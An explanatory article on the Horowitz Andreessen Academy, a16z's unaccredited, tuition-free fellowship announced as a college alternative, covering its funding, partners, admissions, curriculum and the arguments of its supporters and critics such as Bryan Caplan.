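# The Horowitz Andreessen Academy, a venture-backed alternative to college

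## What was announced in September 2026, and who is behind it

The Horowitz Andreessen Academy is a for-profit school for people just out of high school who want to start technology companies or work in them. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, announced it on 22 September 2026, and it is due to open in San Francisco in September 2027. Students will have no tests or homework and will not receive a degree. They will spend most of their time on projects they choose, and will also take short classes from company founders and work for a period at a technology company.

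So far the academy has only opened applications. Its first programme, the Founding Class Fellowship, starts in 2027, lasts one year, charges no tuition and has room for about 50 people. The early deadline was 5 November 2026, and a regular round will close on 15 January 2027 if places remain. The academy also hopes to start a two-year programme in autumn 2028, which needs regulatory approval, and expects to charge about as much as elite private universities. Press coverage can look contradictory because reports give the price of different programmes. *Silicon Valley AI Academy Seeks 'Main Character' Students* (Palmer, 2026) describes a school offered for the price of Ivy League tuition, which is the price of the planned two-year programme. *Tech leaders launch tuition-free 'college alternative' in San Francisco*, a report by the San Francisco public radio station KALW, refers to the fellowship.

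Little news has followed the launch. By early December 2026, a month after the early deadline and nine months before the first students arrive, the academy appears to have published no figures for applications or offers, and nothing further about its building. In *Introducing The Horowitz Andreessen Academy*, published on launch day, the chief executive, Gagan Biyani (2026), wrote of the campus in the present tense, placing it "in the heart of San Francisco" and calling it a "honeypot" for ambitious founders.

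### The firm, the chief executive and the $42 million

A venture capital firm collects money from large investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. Most of those companies return little or nothing, so the firm depends on the few that grow to many times their original value. a16z is very large for a venture capital firm. According to its *About Us* page, it recently raised more than $15 billion, which it says was over 18 percent of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. It raised another $1 billion in August 2026 for a fund that invests in the physical build-out of AI, according to CBS News' *Andreessen Horowitz launches AI school as college alternative*.

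The academy is an "incubation", meaning that a16z helped create the company as well as fund it, whereas venture firms usually invest in companies that others have started. Erik Torenberg (2026), a partner at a16z who sits on the academy's board, announced it for the firm in *Incubating The Horowitz Andreessen Academy*. Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm with Marc Andreessen, joined Torenberg and Biyani on the firm's show to present the school, and Biyani lists Andreessen among the school's faculty and guest speakers. Despite these ties, the academy is a separate company, as Roytburg (2026) reported for *Fortune* in *Inside A16z’s $42 million bet to reinvent college for the AI age*.

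Biyani previously co-founded two online education companies, first the course marketplace Udemy and then Maven. The academy departs from that model by requiring students to be together in one city. Biyani has been open about it being a commercial venture. He told Roytburg that higher education is a $2 trillion industry and that the academy's backers see "lots of ways to turn this into a successful business."

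The academy has raised $42 million, including $35 million from a16z. The $35 million figure appears in both Slashdot's *Andreessen Horowitz Launches AI/Company-Building School As a College Alternative* (2026), a digest of the launch coverage, and The Madera Tribune's *Educating the few for the future*, an opinion column that quotes Kevin Haynes of the business magazine *Inc.* The other $7 million came from individuals, including Tobi Lütke, who runs the online-shop company Shopify; Tony Xu, who runs the delivery company DoorDash; Garry Tan, who heads the startup school Y Combinator; and Fidji Simo, a former chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The academy also lists Simo among the people its students will learn from.

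a16z's $35 million is less than a quarter of one percent of the $15 billion the firm had just raised, but it is a large sum for a school of 50 people. The $42 million comes to $840,000 for each member of the founding class, although it also has to set up the company and fund it towards 2028, so not all of it will go on the first year's teaching.

### What the ten founding partners supply

Ten companies have signed on as "founding partners". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI develop large AI models, and Nvidia designs the chips that most such models run on. Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. Anduril makes drones and other military equipment. Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency exchange, Stripe processes online payments, and Replit sells an AI tool for writing software. According to Roytburg, most of the ten come from a16z's network.

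Biyani's launch post lists three kinds of contribution that the companies will make, "depending on the partner": access to computing and hardware, help designing the curriculum, and hands-on learning. The last includes "co-ops", the academy's word for periods of full-time work at a company that count as part of the course. Biyani told Roytburg that the commitments "vary" and that "Not all of them are going to take students for hiring." Some will give only computing, hardware credits or advice. In the firm's announcement, Torenberg writes that students "may have opportunities" to work at the ten companies. Biyani names Stripe and Google as examples of where a co-op might take place, but the launch statements don't specify what each of the other eight has promised.

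Every student in the founding class is to receive at least $50,000 in compute credits and $5,000 for travel. Compute credits are prepaid use of AI models, or of the computers that run them. Like a gift card, they can be spent only on what the supplier sells. The partner companies are providing the credits and related technical resources, according to Mediafax's *Silicon Valley lansează o alternativă la facultate pentru tinerii pasionați de AI*, a Romanian news report that gives more detail on the academy's terms than most American coverage. For 50 students, the credits come to about $2.5 million at face value. They probably cost the suppliers less than that, because a company that gives away use of its own model pays only the expense of running it.

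Besides the ten, the academy has a longer list of "hiring partners", including the data company Databricks and the aircraft maker Boom Supersonic. There are more than 40 according to Biyani's post and "50-odd" according to Roytburg. These companies have agreed to interview or consider the academy's students, but they "are not committed to hiring a certain number", Biyani told Roytburg. The academy doesn't guarantee anyone a job or a paid internship, and its FAQ, as Roytburg quotes it, describes co-ops as "typically" paid. Biyani's post also cites more than 19,000 open roles at over 850 companies in which a16z has invested. That figure covers vacancies across the firm's whole portfolio, not places held for students, and it doesn't show how many would suit a nineteen-year-old without a degree.

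The Horowitz Andreessen Academy also advertises the chief executives of half its founding partners. Its home page shows Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Patrick Collison of Stripe, and Biyani's post adds Brian Armstrong of Coinbase and Amjad Masad of Replit. The home page also shows Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which is not a founding partner, so a person's inclusion there is evidence of a personal promise to appear. In most cases that promise is modest. Biyani told Roytburg that most of the best-known names are guests who will "come in for a talk or a fireside chat."

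### Whether the companies also put in money

Describing the academy as "backed by OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic" is accurate if "backed" means that these companies have lent their names and promised some mix of the help just described. Many readers will take it to mean that the companies are investors and own part of the school, but published accounts conflict on whether they are.

CBS News reported that a group of technology companies and investors, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, "seeded the program with a $42 million investment". The Madera Tribune's column similarly says a16z raised the $42 million "along with its founding partners". Roytburg, however, attributes the whole sum to a16z and a group of individual investors, and KALW attributes it to the firm "and other funders".

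Roytburg's version seems more likely to be right. She interviewed Biyani, and her article separates the funders from the companies that supply computing, credits or advice. Biyani's own description of what the ten will offer does not include money. a16z put in $35 million of the $42 million, leaving $7 million that the wealthy individuals listed could easily have supplied. It would be odd to say that six of the world's largest technology companies seeded the fund if together they had contributed only part of that $7 million.

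Both newsrooms seem to have worked from similar material, and CBS News seems to have made the mistake by combining two separate statements. KALW names the same six companies as CBS News and leaves out the same four (Anduril, Coinbase, Replit and Stripe), but it calls the six founding partners and mentions the funding in a separate sentence. The Madera Tribune piece is even weaker evidence that the partners invested. It is an opinion column based on Haynes's article, and in the sentence it quotes about the partners, Haynes describes them as providing resources, helping with courses and perhaps giving students work, but doesn't mention investing.

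The main investor is a16z, individuals supplied the rest of the money, and the ten companies' known contributions are in kind. One cannot quite rule out that a founding partner also holds a small stake, because private companies in the United States do not have to publish their shareholders' names. But the only evidence for it is one sentence in CBS News and one in a column.

### Legal status

The academy is unaccredited, meaning that no approved outside body has recognized it as meeting set standards of teaching, staffing and finance. In the United States, students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited institutions, so the academy will take no federal student aid. Colleges seldom accept credits from unaccredited schools, and the academy offers neither a degree nor transferable credit. Someone who spends the year there and then goes to university will start as a first-year student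 or, if they had already started university, where they left off.

The lack of federal aid matters less for the founding class because there is no tuition to borrow for, and Mediafax notes that a student can treat the fellowship as a gap year before college. Biyani told Roytburg that "we believe in college". Students must still find and pay for their own housing in San Francisco. The lack of aid will matter far more to anyone who enters the two-year programme, if regulators approve it.

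### Who may apply

Accounts of the entry rules differ, including on how much college an applicant may have completed. Biyani's launch post addresses people who have finished high school or are in "the first or second years of college". CBS News puts the limit at two completed years of coursework at an "elite university". Mediafax reports a stricter rule for the 2027 class, under which applicants must finish high school by August 2027 and have completed no more than one year of full-time college since graduating.

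Biyani's wording and Mediafax's may be compatible, depending on when the academy counts years of college. A student who is in the second year this winter has completed only one, and would meet both requirements if the academy counts at the time of application. By the start of the programme in September 2027, the same student will have completed two, and would fail the stricter requirement if the academy counts then. The CBS News version conflicts with the one-year limit in either case. Mediafax's version is the most reliable because it gives a cut-off date and specifies full-time study, the kind of detail found in admissions terms rather than a launch-day summary. Mediafax also reports that the academy accepts applicants from abroad.

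The sources also conflict on age. In *Introducing Horowitz Andreessen Academy*, a post on his personal newsletter, Torenberg described "a two-year residential program" for people aged 16 to 22, but Roytburg reported that there is no minimum age. Torenberg's description also doesn't match the founding class's fellowship, which lasts one year and leaves students to find their own rooms. He was probably describing the school that he and his colleagues hope to run from 2028. Instead of an age limit, the class now applying has limits on when applicants finished high school and how much college they have attended since. A 22-year-old can apply, but not if they started college at 18 and stayed.

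The academy selects applicants based on what they have already made. Biyani calls the standard "proof of work", which can mean software, a product, research or a community the applicant has built, although the academy still asks for a school transcript and standardised test scores. Its home page profiles several early applicants. One has built an AI tool for indexing books that earns six figures a year in subscriptions, another has raised $100,000 for a company that engineers enzymes, and a third has expanded a non-profit to more than 300 chapters. Roytburg described some of these profiles on the day of the launch, so the academy had evidently begun to gather applicants before then.

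Applicants like these make the academy hard to judge, and three terms from the economics of education help. *Human capital* is the skill and knowledge that make a person more productive. If the academy adds to it, students leave better able to build a product or run a company, and employers pay them more because their work is better. *Signalling* is the theory that a credential raises pay because only able and persistent people tend to get it, so it shows employers abilities the holder already had. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University whom Roytburg interviewed, has written a book arguing that college works mostly this way. A place among 50 people picked by a16z's school could also act as a signal, even without a degree.

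The third term, *selection effect*, is the part of a programme's results that comes from whom it admits rather than what it does for them. Suppose the student with the book indexer joins the founding class and in 2030 runs a company worth $50 million. The academy could truthfully list that company among its graduates' achievements, but to judge how much credit the academy deserved, an outsider would need to know what the student would have built by then without it.

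## The founders' case and the programme built on it

The founders' argument starts with AI. In the firm's announcement, Torenberg writes that the internet let people know anything and that AI now lets them do anything. He calls this an age of "infinite doing", in which people are limited only by their creativity, and he thinks it requires a new kind of school.

The reasoning is roughly as follows. Twenty years ago, anyone who wanted to start a software company needed knowledge and years of practice, or the money to hire people who had both. Search engines and free lectures made the knowledge easier to get, but people still needed the practice, because reading about a payments system doesn't enable anyone to build one. AI models that write working software have now reduced the need for that practice too. An eighteen-year-old with these tools still lacks the judgement to pick something worth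 making and the ability to persuade other people to use it. People mostly learn these skills by making things and seeing what happens, so a school should have its students building from the start and fit the classes around the work.

Biyani says a student can now think of a business in the morning and have revenue by sundown. He also claims that building, besides earning money, is how young people make lasting friends, become useful at work and find out what they enjoy. Horowitz's claim is narrower. In a statement that CBS News quotes, he said that the training that worked for the Industrial Revolution won't map perfectly onto the AI revolution, so "somebody has to pioneer" a replacement. A person who doubts Torenberg's age of infinite doing could still agree with Horowitz that somebody should try a new kind of training.

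Some evidence suggests that people are starting companies younger. Garry Tan, who heads Y Combinator and has invested in the academy, said in October 2025 that the number of founders aged 18 to 22 in Y Combinator's programme was growing increasingly fast, according to Inc. Russia. AI may have lowered the age at which someone can make a product worth selling, but the trend could also reflect a change in investors' tastes. It is too early to know how those companies will do.

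The weakest step in the founders' argument is the inference that taught knowledge matters less because building is cheap. Someone who has an AI model write a payments system must still notice when it charges a customer twice and know enough to find out why. The founders seem to accept this, because their first list of courses includes a hard technical course on running AI models efficiently. They disagree with universities about when to teach theory and how much of it to teach. A computer science student usually spends years on theory before building anything that strangers use, whereas the academy wants its students to start with a product and learn what it requires.

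### Why they want a school and not a website

Torenberg has two answers to the objection that cheap tools and free lectures could equally be a reason to stay at home, where people can take courses sold by Udemy, Biyani's first company. The simpler answer, from his newsletter, is that "content is not coaching". A video can explain how to raise money from investors, but the person who made it knows nothing about the viewer's company or temperament.

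His other answer is friends. Torenberg writes that a student meets more people in more settings in four years of college than most people meet in the following twenty. Group projects let students find out at little risk who works hard and who quits, and he credits these projects with many of the best founding teams of the past two decades. A gifted teenager today rarely has dozens of equally sharp people within walking distance. Their friends are in online chat groups and at hackathons (weekend programming contests). Torenberg considers those networks real but shallow, and a teenager who skips college may never find better ones.

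Most of this is praise for college, which is odd in an announcement of an alternative, but it is probably the founders' best argument. AI has not made good colleagues easier to find, so the case for gathering talented young people in one place would hold even if the talk of infinite doing were exaggerated.

The founding class may get only part of what Torenberg describes. He writes about trading music with "the person down the hall", but the organisers will only suggest places for students to live, according to Inc. Russia. Each student will have about 49 classmates, fewer people than live in many dormitories. Biyani plans to make up for some of this with family dinners, book clubs, museum visits and weekend trips. Packy and Danco, two technology writers who both enjoyed college, saw these plans as a "bundle of life experience" and not just an apprenticeship in their friendly essay *Would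 We Send Our Kids to HAA?*. But they pictured the students in "a residential setting", so they may have been counting on shared housing that the first class won't have.

The founders expect San Francisco to supply the rest. Torenberg says people there answer emails from strangers, and anyone who finds the address of an event can usually walk in. He cites Patrick Collison of Stripe, who advises people aged 10 to 20 to find a way to travel there. Biyani favours the city because he believes it has more technical talent for its size than anywhere else on Earth, and plenty of employers close by. Being near employers matters to a school with few full-time teachers, because a chief executive can give up an afternoon to talk to fifty teenagers nearby but would be unlikely to fly across the country to do it.

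If the city is as open as Torenberg says, an ambitious eighteen-year-old could move there without joining a programme. The academy would add a group of people their age, staff who make introductions, and free computing. It may also make the move easier to explain to parents. Biyani ends his launch post by telling parents they were always right about how special their child is.

### "We believe in college"

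Biyani told Roytburg that "we believe in college". He was arguing instead against the view, common in Silicon Valley, that an eighteen-year-old is worth backing only if they have a startup idea to spend a decade on. The academy is looking for people who haven't found that idea yet, whom Roytburg calls "pre-idea founders".

The academy falls somewhere between a four-year degree and dropping out to run a company, which the Thiel Fellowship pays young people to do. The founding class gives up one year. A student who decides in March to study biology instead can start college at nineteen, having lost some time but with no tuition debt from the academy. Someone who has dropped out and taken investors' money has employees and shareholders to think about. A year of trying things is a sensible offer for someone talented but undecided, and would be even if every claim about AI were wrong. The case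 is much weaker for the planned programme, which would take two years and charge tuition.

Andreessen has been harsher about universities than Biyani. The introduction to *The Question of Education* (Andreessen and Field, 2020), a podcast on the value of degrees, compares the education system to a cartel. It also criticises "accreditation capture", the idea that established colleges have too much influence over the bodies that decide whether a new one may open, but acknowledges that degrees matter. In 2023 Andreessen agreed to lecture in a summer programme at the University of Austin, a new Texas institution that promotes itself as a home for open debate. Mathews (2023), in *A Texas university created by Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale*, reported that it was unclear whether Andreessen had also given money. He and Horowitz then made a three-part podcast series on universities. In the second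 part, according to a16z, they discussed ways to fix existing institutions and opportunities for startups, including entirely new schools. The last part, The Ben & Marc Show's *Higher Education Crisis* (2024), compared a Harvard education with a Thiel Fellowship. In July 2025 *Fortune* and other outlets reported on private messages in which Andreessen described Stanford and MIT as mainly political lobbying operations. Inc. Russia reports that Biyani said on television that Andreessen and Horowitz had long discussed rethinking higher education before deciding to start something themselves. The academy resembles the startups they talked about on the podcast more than it resembles the University of Austin, which set out to win the right to grant degrees and then seek accreditation.

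### The year from September to August

The founding class will spend September to April in San Francisco, May abroad, and June to August in a co-op at a company. Biyani gives the example of a student who goes to Japan for three weeks to do a project. The academy would help pay for the trip and introduce the student to useful people on arrival.

The Horowitz Andreessen Academy's home page illustrates a day on campus with four pictures: building a humanoid robot, lunch with friends, a talk by Sam Altman and independent study of calligraphy. No student has yet had such a day, but the mixture fits the priorities Biyani described to Roytburg. Teaching, he said, "is not the primary thing we plan on doing." The academy mainly offers students the chance to pursue their own objectives.

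The calendar fits the founders' description of co-ops less well, because it has only one co-op period, three months in the summer. Torenberg presents co-ops as a chance to work during the year, "not just over the summer", and to rotate through so many roles that students learn what they like. Biyani similarly suggests that a student could stay with one company throughout their time at the academy or try several of different sizes. Three months is enough for one job, or perhaps two short ones, about what a university student gets from an internship. The founders' description would make more sense in a two-year programme. Students could also work part-time during the months on campus, since Biyani includes "operating at companies" among their activities outside class, but that would fall well short of the full-time immersion he and Torenberg describe.

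The fixed calendar suits undecided students better than those who already have a business. If two classmates started a company in January and had paying customers by April, the standard calendar would have them go abroad for a month and then work for somebody else until the end of August. A school that wants to produce founders would presumably let them stay with their customers, and with only fifty students it could easily make exceptions.

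Biyani expects graduates to either start a venture or join a fast-growing technology company at the end of the year, and he doesn't rank one above the other. His examples of impressive builders include employees in finance and marketing as well as people who work on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The founders' case is therefore more modest than the launch publicity suggests. A graduate who becomes a good early employee at a startup counts as a success, and there are far more of those jobs than chances to found a successful company.

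### Pursuits

At the academy, a Pursuit is a project that a student chooses and runs. Biyani calls Pursuits the "core unit of education". One might be a company, a piece of research, a film or what he calls a rabbit hole, a subject explored for its own sake. Students can run several at once, with weekly progress reviews, and they take their problems to coaches, mentors and visitors. The $50,000 in compute credits matters most for Pursuits, because a student training a robot's control software, for example, can try many versions without asking anyone for money.

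Students will choose their own projects, with help from the academy. This follows from the argument about AI. If choosing what to make is now the scarce skill, a school that assigns projects makes the most important decision for its students. Biyani wants students to set audacious goals and take "extreme ownership" of the outcome, which means that nobody else is to blame if a project fails.

Dropping grades follows from the same idea. A founder can learn more from whether users come back than from a grade. But a student in the third month of a research project has no users, and may be unable to tell whether the work is going slowly because it is hard or because the idea is bad. That student depends on the coaches far more than one who is selling software, so the quality of the coaching will probably decide whether Pursuits work for students who aren't founding companies.

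### Courses, and who has agreed to teach them

Courses will last between two days and four weeks. Torenberg names five: Frontier Systems, The Modern Software Developer, The Craft of Selling, AI Inference Engineering, and Origins and Innovations in Digital Computing 1940–2025. Inference means running a trained AI model, and inference engineers try to make models answer quickly and cheaply. Students will also study fundraising and storytelling, according to CBS News. Run one after another, the five named courses would fill at most 20 of the roughly 34 weeks on campus.

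According to Torenberg, students will study a person's complete work and then talk to that person. He also suggests two kinds of assignment now that a model can do most ordinary homework. One is a problem so hard that nobody could solve it without AI. For the other, students invent problems that AI can't yet solve, write the solutions themselves, and collect both in a data set. The second would be demanding, because a student has to understand a subject well to find where a strong model fails, and it will get harder every year as the models improve. AI companies use data sets like these to train and test their models, so the work could have some value outside the classroom.

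The founders believe that practitioners teach better than academics, and Biyani promises that students will learn from the people their textbooks are about rather than from the authors. This argument is strongest for knowledge that changes too fast for textbooks or that nobody has written down. An engineer who spent last month halving the cost of running a model knows things that no textbook contains, and someone who has sold software to a hundred reluctant companies knows what a customer's silence means. But being good at a job doesn't mean being able to explain it to a beginner, and the founders offer no evidence that famous operators can do both.

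The founders don't apply the principle strictly, either. Torenberg says the instructors will include people who write textbooks. The home page lists the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-wrote an economics textbook. Torenberg's examples of classes that teach life skills come from business schools: Interpersonal Dynamics and Jeffrey Pfeffer's Paths to Power at Stanford, and Deepak Malhotra's course on negotiation at Harvard. He says classes like these will be central to the curriculum. All of them developed at accredited universities over many terms, with teachers who could see what worked and try again the next year.

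It is easy to overestimate how much teaching the famous names will do. The home page shows 14 people and links to 243 more, which comes to about five for every student. Roytburg reports that they fall into three groups with very different duties:

- Guest speakers, who include most of the famous names, come only for a talk or an informal interview.
- Faculty members commit to courses of several sessions. Biyani named two who have agreed: Max Mullen, a co-founder of Instacart, and Steven Sinofsky, who used to run the Windows business at Microsoft.
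- Mentors hold office hours, when students can bring them problems.

Others may have agreed to teach since, and a year is enough time to find them. Roytburg doesn't make clear which courses Mullen and Sinofsky will teach. A talk by Altman might provide the inspiration or introductions that Biyani lists among the benefits of visitors, but it won't teach anyone inference engineering. The academy needs perhaps a dozen people for that, who will come back every day for two or three weeks, prepare properly and read students' work. They matter much more to the quality of the teaching than the other two hundred or so people listed.

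### What Bloom's tutors did

Torenberg supports the promise of individual coaching with a famous result in education research. *The 2 Sigma Problem*, a 1984 paper by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor did better than 98 percent of pupils in an ordinary class, a figure Torenberg gives correctly. He adds that people long considered such teaching unrealistic, and says the academy will be able to find a tutor on any topic a student wants. A young film-maker would get notes from award-winning directors, and a student interested in research would work with scientists at leading AI companies and present papers at the field's main conferences.

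Bloom based the claim on experiments by two of his doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught schoolchildren units of about three weeks on subjects new to them, such as probability and map-making. Some children were in a conventional class of about thirty. Others were in a class of the same size that used "mastery learning", in which they took short tests along the way and went back over whatever they had got wrong before moving on. The rest also had these tests and corrections, but a tutor taught them singly or in groups of two or three. All the children then took a final test on the unit.

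The average tutored child scored about two standard deviations above the average of the conventional class. A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, a pupil one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84 percent of the group, and a pupil two above it scores higher than about 98 percent. The mastery class was of ordinary size and had no tutors, but it tested pupils often and made them fix their mistakes. It averaged about one standard deviation above the conventional class, half the gain of the tutored children.

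Later researchers have found much smaller effects. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments on human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, enough to lift a typical pupil above about 79 percent of the comparison group. He also pointed out that Bloom's tutors held their pupils to a higher standard on practice tests than the mastery-class teachers did, which probably inflated Bloom's result. In 2020 the economists Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring for schoolchildren and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which would lift a typical pupil above about 64 percent. That is still large for education research, and few other ways of helping pupils do as well, but it is less than a fifth of the effect Bloom reported.

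Even the smaller numbers are hard to apply to the academy. The studies tested children on material that somebody else had chosen, whereas the academy's students will choose their own goals and take no tests. Bloom's tutors also worked through a fixed unit with a child over repeated sessions, checking for mistakes. A mentor with office hours can usefully answer the questions a student thinks to ask, but students often don't know what they have misunderstood. To copy Bloom's method, the academy would have to bring back the frequent testing it has promised to remove.

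Few would dispute the more general point that individual attention helps people learn. The "problem" in Bloom's title was that tutoring cost too much to give to everybody, and he wanted to find ways of teaching groups that worked as well. With $42 million and fifty students, the academy can afford tutors in its first year. Whether it gets the benefit depends on how many of its mentors will do the slow, regular work that tutoring involved in Bloom's experiments.

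### Admission by "proof of work"

The founders' belief in building also determines whom they admit. The reasoning behind "proof of work" is that a finished product shows directly what someone can do, while a diploma or a high grade shows that they met a school's requirements. An employer can try the product, look at how it works and ask its users about it. On this view, a portfolio is now better evidence of ability than a diploma. The academy applies this view both when it chooses students and when it sends them to employers with a year of projects and no degree.

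The early applicants on the home page have offered very different kinds of proof. One designed and printed low-cost prosthetic arms and gave them away. Another built a six-jointed robot arm from scratch. A third helped create and teach what the page describes as MIT's first class on AI agents, and a fourth made an AI dating coach that has collected 1.7 million likes. A working robot arm is good evidence of engineering ability. Likes show that a person can attract attention, which helps sell a product but is weak evidence that the product is good. Raising $100,000 for an enzyme company, as one applicant did, shows that an investor believed in the idea. The academy has to compare all of these without a common scale.

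AI makes the comparison harder, in a way that undermines the founders' own argument. If, as they say, a teenager can go from an idea to revenue in a day, then having built an app is much weaker evidence of talent than it was in 2020, when it took months of stubborn work. Apps will become weaker evidence still as the tools improve. Achievements that involve other people are more reliable evidence, because a student can't easily use a model to recruit 7,000 volunteers for a non-profit or to fake customers who keep paying for a year. The academy will probably give such achievements more and more weight, and question applicants closely about the choices they made in their projects.

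Asking for a transcript and test scores as well is a sensible precaution, even for a school with no grades or tests of its own. A transcript covers four years of work under many teachers, and an applicant sits a standardised test without help from an AI model or a parent. Both give the academy some check on a portfolio that it can't fully verify. It will therefore choose its first fifty students partly by the measures that Stanford and MIT use, from among people whom those universities would often be glad to admit.

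## The critics' case and the reforms they would prefer

Fifty people whom Stanford would gladly admit will probably do well wherever they go. Even Bryan Caplan, an economist who argues that college is mostly a credential and one of the academy's best-known doubters, told Roytburg he thinks it will work for its first 50 students. But he said that what suits "50 handpicked people" would fail even with the top 5,000, and that MIT would last for centuries.

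Palmer reported that a harsher critic called the academy a "techno-fascist" power grab. Caplan's doubt is more interesting because he has about as low an opinion of what colleges teach as Andreessen does.

### Why an opponent of college doubts the alternative

Caplan published his book *The Case Against Education* in 2018, and Andreessen had him on the firm's podcast that year. *The Case Against Education, From Signaling to Rainbow's End* (Caplan, Andreessen and Chokshi, 2018) discusses the book's main claim, that education pays mostly because of signalling and credential inflation rather than learning. The book also explains why a school without degrees probably can't compete with MIT, even though this claim suggests that it could do so quite easily.

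Caplan argues that employers want people who are intelligent, hard-working and willing to do what others expect of them, a trait he calls conformity. An interview reveals little of this. A degree is better evidence, because finishing one takes four years of turning up, doing some dull work and following the path that society expects of a capable eighteen-year-old. Conformity causes the most trouble for alternatives to college. An employer could test intelligence in an afternoon, but no test shows whether someone will still be doing the tedious parts of a job in the third year. Going out of one's way to avoid college also gives employers a reason to doubt one's conformity. Cheap substitutes for college therefore tend to attract clever people who dislike rules, and they get a bad reputation when employers notice this.

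One piece of evidence in the book is that pay jumps at graduation. A student who leaves one term early has learned nearly everything a graduate has, but typically earns much less. Economists who believe college mainly builds human capital reply that students who quit so close to the end may differ from graduates in ways that also affect their work.

Credential inflation means that employers ask for higher qualifications as more people obtain them. Caplan compares it to a concert, where one person can see better by standing up, but nobody sees better if everyone stands. So he can believe, without contradicting himself, that college wastes society's money and that a talented teenager should still go to MIT.

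A class of fifty might escape the problem because an employer can look at each student individually, a partner at a16z can phone to vouch for them, and nobody will assume that they came because they couldn't get into a university. A class of five thousand would be somewhat larger than the first-year classes of MIT, Stanford and Harvard combined. It would take about one in 800 of the Americans who finish high school each year, compared with one in 80,000 for a class of fifty. At that size, most employers would have to judge an applicant by what they knew of the school's average graduate, and they have had more than 150 years to learn what MIT's are like.

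The academy's answer is "proof of work", which is a good answer because Caplan's theory depends on employers being unable to see what an applicant can do. Admission will also involve interviews and reasoning tests, according to Infobae's *Sin exámenes y gratis el primer año* (2026), a Spanish-language report that draws on *Forbes* and Bloomberg. From a product and a reasoning test, an employer can learn a lot about an applicant's ability and something about their persistence, but less about how they take instructions from a manager they disagree with. Three months in a co-op would help show that, and a reference from Stripe might persuade another technology company more than a diploma would.

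Biyani can also say that he never promised to replace MIT. He wrote on X that the academy could be "an elite institution that attracts top-tier talent", according to Hindustan Times' *Tech elite's new school aims to replace university*. Such an institution can stay small. Caplan's objection is more damaging to Horowitz's hope that the academy will pioneer a way to train people for a new economy, because others would need to be able to adopt its methods.

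Caplan would prefer to spend much less public money on education overall and to shift what remains towards vocational training. The academy takes no federal aid, which is at least one merit by that standard.

### Breadth, and room to change direction

Some critics think more highly of college than Caplan does, and they point to everything else it provides. The academy's two namesakes made a similar point in *Crisis in Higher Ed & Why Universities Still Matter* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), where they counted twelve functions of the modern university and said that universities matter tremendously but are in crisis. The academy takes on only a few of those functions.

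Jim Glynn, an emeritus professor of sociology who taught college for 36 years, made the case for breadth in The Madera Tribune. He accepts that a few people who are far ahead by the end of high school might do better elsewhere. But he argues that college helps the vast majority continue to socialise while their brains are still developing, introduces them to new concepts and methods of analysis, and prepares them to keep learning for life. The academy reminds him of graduate school, where students more or less lead the classes and a professor is there to help. Graduate students have usually already spent four years finding out what their field contains and whether they like it.

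The academy's students will spend 75 to 80 percent of their time on projects, Infobae reports, which leaves the equivalent of seven or eight weeks of full-time classes over the roughly 34 weeks on campus. Most of the announced subjects suit a person who has already settled on technology, but many eighteen-year-olds haven't settled on any field. In 2017 the US Department of Education's statistics office reported that about a third of students who had started a bachelor's degree changed their major within three years. At a university, a student who loses interest in robotics and becomes interested in plant disease can move to another department, which has laboratories and other people studying the same thing. At the academy, that student might get only an introduction to a plant scientist.

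In the founders' defense, Torenberg promises tutors on any topic, the speakers include a philosopher and an economist, and Biyani expects conversations about philosophy at three in the morning. This gives students more to choose from, but universities also require subjects that students would never have chosen, and some students find their careers that way. Caplan would answer that most students take the easiest course that meets the requirement and then forget it, and he would often be right. Compulsory breadth probably helps a minority of students a great deal and the rest very little.

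This objection is weak for the founding class, since anyone who wants four years of broad study can still go to college afterwards. It is stronger for the planned two-year programme, because fewer people would go on to college after it.

Some people who want breadth think that a small new school could provide it better than a university. In *What Comes After the Multiversity?*, written a few months before the academy's launch, the historian Nils Gilman proposed a college much like the academy. It would start with 70 or 80 students and offer a two-year program, without accreditation, sports teams or fraternities. But the students and a core of tutors would live together on one site, share meals and hold weekly town meetings, and the curriculum would be the liberal arts, from literature and philosophy to physics and computer science.

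Gilman and the academy's founders give similar reasons. Gilman thinks education should now develop what AI can't do for people, such as setting their own goals and cultivating taste. Torenberg believes deciding what to make has become the scarce skill. They disagree about how young people acquire that skill. Gilman would have students read and argue with a tutor, while the academy would have them build something and see who uses it. Biyani has likened the academy to Oxford's tutorial system, according to Hindustan Times, and Gilman calls his college a cross between Plato's academy and an Oxford tutorial. The Oxford comparison fits Gilman's plan better, because students at the academy set the question themselves. An Oxford tutor sets the question and the reading, and the student defends an essay on it, usually every week.

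### Classmates from outside one industry

David Deming, an economist and the dean of Harvard College, argues that universities should now concentrate on community. In *David Deming on the Future of Universities in the Age of AI*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he divided the history of universities into eras by what was scarce. At first, books were scarce. John Harvard's founding gift was a library of four hundred books, and when fire destroyed many of the college's books in the 1700s, its governors sent the students home. Later, expertise was scarce, but AI is now making it plentiful. Deming thinks universities can still offer a group of people learning together, because people can't learn virtues such as justice, integrity and fairness from behind a screen.

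The academy's founders agree with nearly all of this, which is why they are opening a building in San Francisco. But the academy will choose about fifty people for their wish to build things, put them in a city dominated by the industry most of them hope to join, and have people from that industry do most of the teaching. At a university, a first-year student may live between a future nurse and a violinist, and eat with someone who considers startups a waste of talent. Explaining an idea to people who don't share its assumptions is good practice for anyone, including founders, whose customers will mostly be such people.

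Elite universities are narrower than that picture suggests, since many of their graduates go into finance, consulting and technology. The academy's students will also have a city around them, though they will have to seek out strangers there, whereas students in a dormitory meet them in daily life.

### A credential that travels

A bachelor's degree is useful even where nobody has heard of the university that awarded it. Medical schools, most law schools and most graduate programmes in the United States require one, as do many public-sector jobs. The H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners, also normally requires a bachelor's degree or its equivalent in work experience. The academy accepts applicants from abroad, and some of them will want to stay in San Francisco.

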